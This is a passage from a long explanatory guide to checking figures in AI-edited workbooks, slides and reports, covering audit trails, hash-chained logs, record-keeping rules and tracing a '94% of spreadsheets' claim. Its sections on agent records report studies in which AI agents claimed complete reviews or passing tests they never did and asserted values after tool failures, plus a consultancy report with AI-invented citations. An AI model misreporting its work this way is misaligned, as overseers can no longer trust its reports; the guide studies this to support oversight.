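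4. The author points at the new phrase, checks which data light up, and accepts or rejects the expression.

Sometimes the expression runs but keeps producing a different phrase from the one in the text. The original claim may be wrong, so the author can change the text to match the output. Piscitelli and colleagues also suggest that readers could use the tool on other people's finished documents to reconstruct how the claims relate to the data.

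The example report says that revenue "grew by a quarter to £0.5m", with 62% from North, and the tool covers only part of that sentence. It can express North's share as a percentage of the total. For "grew", it relies on small helper functions, one of which compares two numbers and returns "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging". A past-tense version of that function would work for the report.

"A quarter" and "£0.5m" are harder, because Piscitelli and colleagues list rounding and multiplicative expressions as future work. They haven't studied approximations such as "around 50%" either, but they don't expect them to be particularly difficult. Somebody would have to write a helper that returns "a quarter" for growth between, say, 24.5% and 25.5%. After the correction to 18.75%, the helper would need another rule. It could return "19%", or "almost a fifth" if its author had decided how close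 "almost" must be. Words such as "sharply" will probably remain difficult, since people disagree about what they mean.

Piscitelli and colleagues tested the expression-writing step on a sample of tables and descriptions from scientific papers, using GPT-4o. It produced a correct expression for 74.9% of phrases when it was given the exact wording to reproduce, and for 57.1% when that wording was withheld. Success also varied with the kind of phrase:

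| Kind of phrase | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest or lowest value | 97% |
| Value looked up in the table | 77% |
| Comparison | 68% |
| Difference between values | 20% |
| Ranking | 0% |

The low score for differences is a problem for the example, because growth depends on the difference between two years' revenue. Expressions that combined two kinds of operation succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 62% for those with only one kind and 0% for those with three. Newer models may well do better on all of these.

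A more lasting problem is that an expression can produce the right words even when its logic is wrong. Piscitelli and colleagues tested for this by changing the numbers in the tables and rerunning the expressions to see whether the phrases changed as they should. In 121 of 300 test runs, at least one altered table exposed an error, although 42 of those 121 runs still ended in success. One expression took the running time of a system called LSTM from the entry for LSTM2, an error that would have gone unnoticed with the original data.

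A wrong reference is easy to miss when it produces a trend word, because only a few words are possible. Suppose the expression for "grew" compares this year's total with South's revenue instead of last year's total. It still returns the right word, because this year's £475,000 is more than both South's £190,000 and last year's £400,000. If this year's total later falls to £380,000 and South's revenue is unchanged, the correct word would be "shrank", but the expression will still produce "grew".

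The author can catch the mistake at step 4, because South's revenue would light up instead of last year's total. The tool doesn't yet run the tests with altered numbers while an author is working, though Piscitelli and colleagues plan to investigate generating these tests automatically. For now, an author can change last year's revenue to £500,000 in a copy of the data and see whether "grew" becomes "shrank".

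## What an audit trail of AI edits should record

A source note can link the slide's "£475k" to cell B6, but it doesn't explain why the total in B6 fell by £25,000. To find that out, a reviewer needs to know who or what changed the North unit count, on whose instruction, and on what evidence. An audit trail should record these details for every change in a session, including changes nobody asked for.

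### One complete entry

A complete entry for the correction to B2 might look like this, with invented times, version numbers and job titles:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Annual workbook |
| Version before and after | 17 and 18 |
| Location | Revenue sheet, cell B2, named North_units |
| Value before and after | 12,400 and 11,400 |
| Formula before and after | None and none |
| Source record | Sales ledger, North annual total, 11,400 units, read at 10:41 |
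| Instruction | Analyst's message at 10:38, asking for North units of 11,400 in all three files |
| Model | Exact version of the model and of the agent software |
| Tool call | Call 9, a program that wrote 11400 to B2 and saved the file |
| Time of change | 4 March, 10:42:07 |
| Approver | Finance manager, 11:15, for this change only |

The entry gives two versions because "the annual workbook" will soon mean a different file. A reviewer can use version 17 to confirm or restore the old value, and version 18 to check that the agent saved the new one. The location includes a name as well as an address because a cell's address can change. Entries for slides and reports need something similar, such as an identifier for the text box or the words on either side of the number.

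Values and formulas need separate fields. B2 is an input, so "none" is correct in both of its formula fields. But if the agent had typed 475,000 over the formula in B6, only the formula fields (`=B4+B5` before, none after) would show that the formula had been overwritten.

The audit trail should also record the source and the instruction in separate fields, because the analyst's message authorised the change but isn't evidence for it. If the agent took 11,400 from the message and never opened the ledger, the source field should read "none", even if the analyst was sure of the number.

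The model field should record the model version as well as the product name, because the maker can replace the model behind the product. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what settings it used and who had approved them, and they have to piece this together from logs, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exemptions in the audit trail, with the reasons and scope of each. Scope matters in the workbook too, because an approval of one change is better evidence than a single click that covered the whole session.

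The full correction takes eleven entries: one for B2, five for the edits to the slide and the report, four for the cells that Excel recalculated, and one for "£0.5m", which the agent checked and left unchanged. The entry for "£0.5m" is easy to omit because nothing changed, but without it a reviewer can't tell whether the agent decided the phrase was still correct or never noticed it.

### Three records of the same session

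How far a reviewer can trust these fields depends on where their contents come from. The agent usually writes a *summary* of its work at the end of a job. The software that runs the agent can keep a *trace*, a log of each tool call and its result. The application or file store can record the changes themselves as tracked changes, a list of edited cells, or saved versions for comparison.

| What went wrong | Agent's summary | Trace of tool calls | Changes captured in the files |
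|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never updated the deck | May claim that it did | No call that edits the deck | Deck unchanged |
| The program for B2 also overwrote the price | Probably silent | Visible to someone who reads the program | Price changed |
| The agent never checked the ledger | May claim that it did | No call that reads the ledger | Nothing |
| A colleague changed South's revenue meanwhile | Nothing | Nothing | South's revenue changed |

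AI agents' summaries of their work leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the tool logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A short summary is not a problem in itself, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened, but some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files.

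The same study found that when an agent followed its plan, its summary tended to match the log. The further it strayed, the more its summary resembled the plan instead. If an agent planned to update the workbook, the deck and the report but skipped the deck, its summary might therefore still list all three as updated. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often the summaries were false.

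Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for false claims directly. They asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The files fitted within each model's limits, and nobody told the agents to hide anything. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent still didn't open every file, and an AI judge sorted the final reports from those runs:

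| What the report said about coverage | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage. It opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, but claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A sentence such as "I checked the report for other mentions of revenue" is therefore weak evidence that the agent opened the report.

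An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that were contradicted by the agents' recorded actions. All nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a program whose final version it had never run. An agent editing office documents would make a similar mistake if it checked the totals, made one more edit, and then reported that the totals were correct.

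Users also complain that agents misstate what they have done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 such reports, 10.3% of the failures in its collection. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. People rarely post about sessions that went well, so these complaints don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The source field is particularly at risk of fabrication. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agent either asserted a value the tool had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. Agents that received an explicit failure message reported the failure honestly. If a ledger lookup silently returns nothing, an agent might still write "ledger, 11,400" because the analyst's message contained that number. The software should therefore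 copy the source value from the ledger's response, not from the agent's text, and a failed lookup should return an error.

A trace is more reliable than a summary because the software records each call as it happens. But it shows actions better than results. A call can finish without an error and still leave the wrong content in the file, or a colleague's computer can later overwrite the file with an older copy. The trace also misses anything that happens outside the software that keeps it, such as Excel's recalculation.

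Changes captured in the files are the best evidence of what is different now, whoever caused it, but they don't show why it changed. If the agent works through the analyst's account, the file history may attribute the agent's edits to the analyst. Comparing two saved versions also misses a wrong total that was there for ten minutes in between, even if somebody copied it into an email. Tracked changes can be incomplete too, because a program that edits a Word file directly has to write the revision marks itself, or the new text will look as if it had always been there.

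Each entry has to combine several records. Old and new values should come from comparing the saved files, the tool call and its time from the trace, and the instruction from the stored message. Only the agent can explain why it left "£0.5m" unchanged, so the entry should include that explanation and label it as the agent's own.

### How researchers classify agent records

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 71 works and distinguishes records by *origin*, or how they came about. *Instrumented* records come from the software as it runs the agent. *Inferred* records are judgements that a person or a model makes afterwards. *Declared* records are the agent's own statements, which the survey rates as the weakest.

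By this standard, even a complete trace can't establish that the agent relied on the ledger. It can show that the agent opened the ledger and then typed 11,400, but the analyst's message contained the same number. To find out which source the agent used, a tester could rerun the session with 11,300 in a copy of the ledger. If the agent still typed 11,400 and didn't mention the conflict, it took the number from the message. The survey therefore treats such dependence as inferred.

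Records also differ in *assurance*, their protection against later alteration. A record may be logged, tamper-evident, or *attested*, meaning an outsider can verify a guarantee about it, such as a digital signature. Wang and colleagues found no tamper-evident or attested guarantees in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. A plain log is enough for a developer looking for a bug, but not for an auditor who must rely on a log that somebody else controls.

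The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries, none of which tests the complete provenance chain. That chain would run from the evidence and tool results, through the agent's memory and intermediate claims, to its final answer, the changes it made and any repairs. Existing benchmarks test parts of it, such as whether a citation supports a claim or which step caused a failure.

There is no agreed way to score an audit trail, so a buyer can't look up how complete a product's trail is. *Trace completeness* would be the share of events that the trail records. To measure it, a tester would need a controlled run in which other software logs every event, including those the trail misses. Scoring the links between events is harder, because experts can disagree about whether the agent needed a passage that it read.

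The catalogue may have missed a suitable benchmark. Wang and colleagues built it by following citations from 15 chosen works, and no second person independently checked their ratings.

### Making later alteration visible

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from data. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing a single digit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates the hash *h* of entry *n* as

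*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose somebody wants to hide the fact that B2 once contained 12,400. They have several ways to tamper with the eleven entries, and a program that recalculates the chain will catch most of them:

- If they change the old value in entry 1, the contents no longer match that entry's hash.
- If they also recalculate the hash of entry 1, entry 2 still contains the original hash, so the two don't match.
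- If they delete entry 1, the numbering has a gap.
- If they rewrite entry 1 and recalculate all eleven hashes, the chain looks perfect.

Someone with full control of the log can still rewrite it. The defence is to copy the latest hash to a place they can't change, such as storage that locks files against editing. A rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the copy. This protects only entries made before the copy, so a firm that copies the hash once a month leaves up to a month of entries open to alteration.

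Even with a hash chain, a reviewer has to compare the log entries with the ledger and the workbook, because the chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent never opened the ledger but the entry gives the ledger as its source, the chain will preserve that false statement. The chain also can't prove that every change has an entry, since a program that bypasses the log creates no entry to hash.

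Formats for such logs are beginning to appear. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an agent audit format with hash chaining and optional signatures, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

### What auditors, drug makers and banks must keep

Several professions decided what a good record should contain long before AI agents existed. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies and of brokers and dealers. Its *AS 1215* covers the documentation auditors must keep. The standard applies to auditors rather than the companies they audit, so the firm in the example would not have to follow it.

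AS 1215 requires audit documentation to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Auditors have to identify the items they inspected, for example by check number, and keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions. An agent's audit trail should likewise record both figures if a delivery report gave 11,350 units and the ledger gave 11,400.

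Under the standard, if documentation is missing, an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that the auditors did the work. It would make sense to treat an agent's after-the-fact explanation the same way. Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and generally keep it for seven years. Once the file is complete, they may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The deadline for assembling the file used to be 45 days, and Bramwell writes in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper alteration.

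The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation 21 CFR Part 11 applies to companies that keep or submit electronic records under the agency's rules, such as drug and medical device makers. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. An agent's summary of its own edits would fall well short of these requirements. Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show its meaning, such as review, approval or authorship, which would be useful to add to the approver field.

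BCBS 239 is a set of principles published in 2013 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators. It is aimed at the largest, globally important banks, and the committee suggests that national regulators also apply it to banks that are important in their own countries. It concerns the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of a bank's risk figures rather than individual edits. Banks should reconcile risk data with their sources, including accounting data, and work towards a single authoritative source for each type of risk. Where they rely on manual work and spreadsheets, they need controls to limit errors. A bank could log every edit and still fall short if two departments take the same figure from different systems.

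Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but, as *Agent Flight Recorder* points out, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

### What current products keep

Amazon's new editors almost provide the kind of record the example needs. Thakkar (2026) announced Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides on 30 November in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*. Agents can make tracked edits and leave comments, a cursor shows where they are working, and each file has a changelog.

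GeekRadar's *AWS Quick puts an agent inside the document* (2026) describes an Amazon demonstration in which an invented customer agrees to a three-year renewal worth $384,000 a year. The new term appears in a slide headline, a cell in the sales forecast changes, and the agent comments on a document that still gives the term as one year. The comment cites notes from a call, and the author can accept or reject the change. This links the proposed edit to its evidence, although call notes are weaker than a signed contract.

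Millward (2026) reported on 4 December, in *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps*, that Quick Docs had started rolling out and that previews of the other two editors were due in January. Customers won't know until then whether the changelog preserves a workbook's old formulas.

Records for existing Office files are more scattered. Version history in cloud storage preserves earlier copies of a file, but not the instruction behind an edit or the source record. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a Word extension that can edit with track changes on, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint extensions and updates the Word extension* (2026). The reviewer sees the old and new wording and can accept or reject each edit. But AWS stores each conversation with the extension for only 30 days, so the instruction may be gone before anyone questions the figure.

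Some products display their steps as they work. AWS's Quick, for example, shows a description of each step while it builds a new file. This helps someone who is watching, but a description isn't a record of old and new values.

Coherent's AI assistant for Excel stores more detail. It saves the full conversation word for word, including tool calls and their results. By default it also asks the user to approve each change, although users can switch to automatic approval. But the conversation stays in the user's browser profile and never reaches Coherent's cloud, so colleagues can't consult it and it may be lost if the user's laptop is replaced. The application also saves nothing from the temporary agents that the assistant delegates work to.

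Microsoft's Purview service gives administrators an audit log of interactions with the Copilot assistant, according to *Agent Flight Recorder*. This log helps establish who asked for what, but one request can change hundreds of cells, so the log can't replace a list of changes. When Copilot's direct editing of Office files became generally available in April 2026, Microsoft said one of its next tasks was to help users understand what had changed and why.

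An outside model can create a gap in these logs. Microsoft's early-access agents for creating Word, Excel and PowerPoint files use models from Anthropic. As of March 2026, Microsoft warned that data sent to these models is processed outside Microsoft's environments and audit controls, and that its audit and compliance commitments don't apply there. The finished files are still saved in the customer's own storage, so their history should survive, but the customer might have to ask Anthropic what the model received and returned. The terms may differ for other products or have changed since, so a firm should check them before relying on Microsoft's logs.

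### How much to keep

Detailed entries take little storage, so space is a weak reason to leave them out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures of about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for a hash-chained log. The financial modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* required changing about 1,165 cells on average. Logging each cell separately would add only about 0.6 MB and less than a tenth of a second for an average task.

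Complete copies of files take up a lot of space. A 20 MB deck saved 50 times could fill 1 GB. Instead of a full copy, an entry can contain a pointer to a stored copy and that copy's hash, so several entries can share one copy. The firm then has to keep each copy as long as the entries that point to it, because a pointer to a deleted copy is useless.

Privacy is a better reason to record less. A trace can contain everything the agent read, so an agent that searched the analyst's emails for the unit count may have copied unrelated messages into the log. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting less conflicts with proving more, because the withheld material may be what a verifier needs. For the correction to B2, it is usually enough to record the relevant ledger line and the ledger's version, without every customer's name.

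A firm may also have to erase personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* allows this by calculating each entry's hash from a hash of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the firm can erase the content and still verify the chain. This works less well for short numbers, because anyone who has the hash of a unit count, for example, can try every number up to a million until one matches. To prevent this, the software can combine the number with a long random value before hashing it, and destroy that value when it erases the number.

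Few reviewers will work through a log of dozens of tool calls, but most could read the eleven entries for the correction. In a longer session, software can list suspicious entries first, such as those where a typed value replaced a formula, the source field is empty, or the change falls outside the instruction. It can store the rest in case somebody later asks about a particular change, such as the £25,000 fall in revenue.

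## Tracing a single figure back to its origin

An audit trail helps only if somebody was keeping one when the figure changed. Suppose a manager opens an old copy of the example report and reads that revenue "grew by a quarter to £0.5m", with 62% from North. The sentence has no link or source note, and the analyst who wrote it has left. The manager can still do a backward check, but has to work out the route:

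1. Fix the exact meaning. Write down the unit, the period, the population (what the figure covers) and the rounding. "£0.5m" might be revenue for a calendar year or a financial year, with or without sales tax.
2. Search earlier versions and candidate sources. Find the earliest version of the report that contains the figure, then list the workbooks, budgets and emails that existed by that date. Data that nobody had until later can't be the origin.
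3. Reproduce the figure. Redo the calculation from each candidate's data and round the result the same way.
4. Confirm that the source supports the claim. A workbook might contain £500,000 as a forecast, while the report presents it as a result.
5. Stop at a record that someone is answerable for. For units sold, that could be the sales ledger, because somebody in the firm has to keep it correct. A colleague's email repeating the number is only another copy.

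If the trace ends before step 5, the manager should note how far it got and either attribute the figure to the last source reached or remove the figure.

### Why a matching value is weak evidence

A rounded figure can match several totals, so a match alone doesn't identify its source. For example, "£0.5m" fits every total from £450,000 to just under £550,000, so a budget of £480,000 or an order book of £530,000 would match as well as the real revenue.

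A long search makes a false match likely. Suppose the manager checks 20 unrelated amounts, each equally likely to be anywhere between zero and £1m. Each has a 10% chance of rounding to £0.5m, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the figure in the report had been "£500k", each amount would have had a 0.1% chance of matching, and the chance of at least one false match would have been 2%.

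Trying out calculations adds more candidates. Before the correction, North's revenue exceeded South's by £120,000, or 24% of the total. A writer could easily have called that "a quarter" too.

Testing the figures in a sentence together helps to trace them. If "a quarter" means growth on last year's £400,000, to the nearest whole percent, then revenue must have been between £498,000 and £502,000. The range for "£0.5m" alone is 25 times as wide. The workbook with 12,400 North units fits all three figures in the sentence. The corrected workbook fits only "£0.5m", because growth is now 18.75% and North's share is 60%. The sentence therefore almost certainly predates the correction.

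### Where "94% of spreadsheets" came from

In August 2024 the science news site Phys.org published *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, an article supplied by the journal's publisher. It reported that a recent study had found errors in 94% of spreadsheets used in business decision-making. The article doesn't include the number of spreadsheets, the dates of the inspections or a definition of an error, so a checker can't complete even step 1 without going to the study.

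The study is a literature review. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, searched journals and conferences and found 122 relevant papers. They did not inspect a sample of spreadsheets to get the 94%. It appears in their introduction as background, with references 11 and 12:

- Reference 11 is *Test-driven development for spreadsheet risk management*, by McDaid and Rust (2009).
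- Reference 12 is *Two experiments in reducing overconfidence in spreadsheet development*, by Panko (2007).

When software extracts the text of the review, each reference number can end up after its entry instead of before it. A program written for the usual order, with the number first, would then mistake an unrelated article about software engineering for reference 12.

The two references probably report the same finding. Panko takes the 94% from other people's audits of 88 spreadsheets in a later book-chapter version of reference 12, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*. McDaid also co-wrote another paper in 2009, with Bradley, in which they credit the same figure to Panko.

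The trail therefore leads to a table that Panko has published in several versions. The 2016 version covers six sets of inspections. The number of faulty spreadsheets in each set follows from the published percentages, and other versions of the table explain what most of the inspectors counted:

| Inspections | Spreadsheets | Published share with errors | Number with errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
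| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1 | Errors found by a team of three |
| Coopers and Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | 21 | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | 20 | Major errors |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2 | Not stated |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 6 | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2001 | 30 | 100% | 30 | Issues raised about first drafts |
| Total | 85 | 94% | 80 | |

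The average is right, since 80 ÷ 85 is 94.1%. The 88-spreadsheet version adds three workbooks from an industrial firm, all with errors, so its average is 83 ÷ 88, or 94.3%. Both round to 94%, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone which version an author used.

Earlier versions of the figure show how much it depends on which inspections are included. In 2000, Panko gave 91% for the 54 spreadsheets inspected since 1997, and *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) still used that figure. Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets account for nearly all of the rise to 94%.

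The table from 2000 also reports errors in 24% of all 367 spreadsheets inspected, old and new. Its rows add up to only 347. The missing 20 are probably from an audit by Cragg and King, which found errors in five of 20 spreadsheets, according to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*. Adding them gives 89 out of 367, which is 24%. Panko prefers the newer inspections because most of the older ones used methods that were unlikely to catch a majority of errors. That is a fair reason, but someone who reads only "94%" can't know that he chose the newer inspections over the full set.

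### Whether the source supports the headline

The word "critical" in the headline has some basis. Coopers and Lybrand, KPMG and Butler counted only errors above some threshold, and they found such errors in 47 of 52 spreadsheets. But the thresholds differ, and Lawrence and Lee's inspectors commented on drafts that took an average of six revisions to complete. The inspectors of the three extra workbooks in the 88-spreadsheet version reported no wrong results that might have seriously harmed the company.

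The threshold for what counts as an error can greatly change the result. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* describes an older audit of 19 spreadsheets in which four, or 21%, had major errors. Only five had no errors of any kind, so counting every error would give a rate of 74%.

The spreadsheets are also not a random sample of those that businesses use. Rittweger and Langan (2010) note in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* that Lawrence and Lee's were the 30 most financially significant that a consulting firm had audited in the previous year. Such spreadsheets are probably larger than most and so have more places for an error.

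Step 5 is only partly possible. Panko's 2016 paper lists personal messages as the sources for Hicks and Lukasik and a press release for KPMG. Its reference list omits the other three sets, but published accounts of them exist elsewhere. For the 25 spreadsheets in the Hicks, Lukasik and KPMG sets, a checker would have to ask the people or firms involved, more than 25 years later.

*Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a KPMG survey that found major errors in 95% of models and significant accounting errors in 75%. If the survey covered the same 22 models, the difference between 91% and 95% would be a single model (20 versus 21). But no whole number out of 22 gives 75%, since 16 is 73% and 17 is 77%. Either KPMG rounded loosely or the survey covered a different set of models.

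### A second 94%, and an 88%

A checker could also have found the wrong source and stopped there. Powell and colleagues, whose audit of 50 workbooks supplied the error rates discussed earlier, found no errors in three of them, which leaves 47 out of 50, or exactly 94%. Poon and colleagues list that paper as reference 10 in their review, next to the two they cite for the figure.

The value matches, but it comes from a different audit, which counted poor practice as well as wrong results as errors. The same researchers also studied 25 other workbooks, in which developers confirmed the errors, and found that a much lower share had errors. Bradley and McDaid report that nine of the 25 had none, so 64% had at least one.

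Those 25 workbooks may also explain another popular figure. A MarketWatch article, *88% of spreadsheets have errors*, cites a 2008 analysis of multiple studies. Adding the 16 faulty workbooks out of 25 to the earlier 83 out of 88 gives 99 out of 113, or 88%. The study of the 25 workbooks came out in 2007, so the 2008 analysis could have included it. The 88 could instead come from confusion with the 88 spreadsheets behind the 94%. A matching value isn't proof, so a checker would need the 2008 analysis itself to confirm the origin.

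### What each retelling changed

The figure had been changing for years before it reached the news. *Evaluation of an Intelligent Assistive Technology for Voice Navigation of Spreadsheets* (2008) describes work by Powell and by Panko as "two independent studies" showing errors in over 90% of spreadsheets, although Panko had compiled other people's inspections. After the Phys.org article, Slashdot passed the story on to a large technical readership in *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors* (2024).

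| Retelling | What it dropped | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of an Intelligent Assistive Technology for Voice Navigation of Spreadsheets* | The exact percentage and the number of spreadsheets | The claim of two independent studies |
| Bradley and McDaid | The different thresholds | A total of 13 studies, although the average used only seven |
| Rittweger and Langan | Little, since they kept the table and its thresholds | The date 1998, for a table with inspections up to 2004 |
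| Poon and colleagues | The number of spreadsheets, the dates and the thresholds | "In use", which suggests spreadsheets in general |
| *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* | The two references | "Business", "critical" and a new study as the source |
| Slashdot | Nothing important | Nothing important |

The wrong date has an innocent explanation. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 1998) first appeared in a journal, but Panko kept updating it online, and a Society of Actuaries reading list (2008) includes a web version from January 2005. Anyone who cites the 2005 table with the 1998 date sends readers to a paper that can't contain it.

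The backward check didn't take long. By the next morning, a commenter on Slashdot had opened the study, noticed that it was a literature review, and posted both references, but didn't go on to the table. The table does support this sentence: "In six sets of inspections reported from 1995 to 2001, inspectors found errors in 80 of 85 spreadsheets, using different definitions of an error."

### Programs that match claims to data

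Software can do part of step 3 by turning a claim into a database query and comparing the result with the text. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* describes AggChecker, an early system of this kind built by Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2019). It uses the words around a number to guess which query the writer had in mind. For a typical document, it runs tens or hundreds of thousands of candidate queries and marks passages that seem inconsistent with the data, much as a spell checker marks words. In a test on 53 public articles with 392 claims, it found wrong claims in about a third of the articles.

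Newer systems let a language model write the query. *RePanda* (2025) trains a fairly small model on claims paired with working queries. The model translates a claim into a line of code for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and the code is run to get "true" or "false". On TabFact, a standard collection of statements about Wikipedia tables, *RePanda* was right 84% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

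A reviewer can read the query to see which rows and columns it used, which makes it much more useful than a verdict alone. But 84% accuracy is too low to rely on the verdicts without checking them. Suppose a report contains 200 figures, ten of them wrong, and the system is right 84% of the time for both correct and wrong figures. It would flag about eight of the wrong figures and miss the other two. It would also flag about 30 of the 190 correct figures, so only about one flag in five would be a real error.

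The test is also easier than tracing a figure in an office, because the system receives the right table with each claim, while the manager with the old report first has to find the right workbook and the right version.

Typical mistakes include picking the wrong row or misreading a comparison. Growth figures such as "a quarter" may be especially hard, since Piscitelli and colleagues' authoring tool rarely succeeded with differences between values.

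A coincidental match is harder to notice than a failed query. A program that keeps trying queries until one returns the number in the text is doing the long search described above, only much faster. Rerunning the query on altered data, as Piscitelli and colleagues did, can expose a coincidental match.

None of these systems would have caught the problem with the 94%. A correct query of Panko's table would return 94%, so the number would pass the check. The mistakes were in the word "critical" and the phrase "a recent study has found", which a checker can test only by reading the sources.

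### A report with sources that didn't exist

In 2025 Deloitte had to correct a report it had written for the Australian government. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department published it in July.

Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report for the Australian government cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The book didn't exist. According to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* (Associated Press, 2025), Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report, including references to other works that didn't exist and an invented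 quotation from a court judgment.

He found the first error because he knew the field, not because he was checking every reference. A reader from outside the field would have seen an ordinary footnote naming a real professor. Anyone could have discovered that the book was missing by looking up each title in a library catalogue, and anyone with a copy of the judgment could have searched it for the quotation.

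Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A revised version published in October omitted the invented quotation and the non-existent sources, and included a disclosure that the work had involved a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. AI probably caused the errors, though Deloitte did not say so. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

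Rudge was not satisfied with the new references because in some places several real sources had replaced one invented source, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular piece of evidence. The new sources may well support the claims, but a source found after a claim was written can't be where the claim came from. A search for a source that agrees with a finished sentence will often succeed, as will a search for an amount near £0.5m.

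## Checking a set of edits nobody watched

The manager with the old report had only one sentence to trace, but someone whose agent has worked overnight may have hundreds of figures to check across three files, which is too many to trace one at a time.

Suppose the analyst asks the agent on Monday evening to correct North units to 11,400 in the workbook, the deck and the report. On Tuesday morning the files are ready, with a summary saying that every affected figure is up to date. Most of them are, but the files contain four faults:

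- Cell B6 holds a typed 475,000 instead of `=B4+B5`.
- A worksheet of staff pay, which used to be hidden, is now visible.
- The bar on the slide stands at £475,000, but the small workbook embedded behind the chart still contains £500,000.
- The report still says that revenue "grew by a quarter".

Someone who only read the figures on display could find the stale "quarter" but not the typed total or the old chart data.

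ICAEW's *How to Review a Spreadsheet*, published in 2021, describes established practice for a single workbook. The reviewer starts with the workbook's purpose and risks, then examines its structure and input data, checks whether the results look reasonable, and finally tests individual formulas. ICAEW recommends that someone other than the author do this wherever possible, which is a good reason not to accept the agent's check of its own work as the review. A set of edits is easier to review in one way, because the reviewer can compare it with an earlier version, but the review has to cover all three files.

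### Secure the originals

Before the agent starts, somebody should save the three files and the relevant ledger extract where neither the agent nor a colleague can change them. If nobody did, the cloud storage's version history may still have the right copies. The reviewer should also keep the returned files unaltered and run every test on copies.

The saved copy has to be the exact version the agent received. If the analyst fixed a typo in the report after saving the copy, a comparison will make the fix look like the agent's work. Wu and Wu avoided this in their benchmark by comparing each result with the files as they stood when the agent received them, after all preparation was finished.

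Excel's list of recent edits can't replace the originals. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, it shows who changed what, where and when over the past 365 days. But Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says that old values can be missing when code made the edit, and that Excel may clear the list when somebody uploads or replaces the file. Agents often edit through code and then save a new file, so an empty list isn't evidence that nothing changed.

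### Compare everything the files contain

A *diff* is a computed list of the differences between two versions of a file. For a workbook, it should cover typed values, formulas and calculated results separately. In the example, comparing results alone shows B6 changing from 500,000 to 475,000, as the reviewer expects. Only comparing the formulas shows that `=B4+B5` was removed from the cell.

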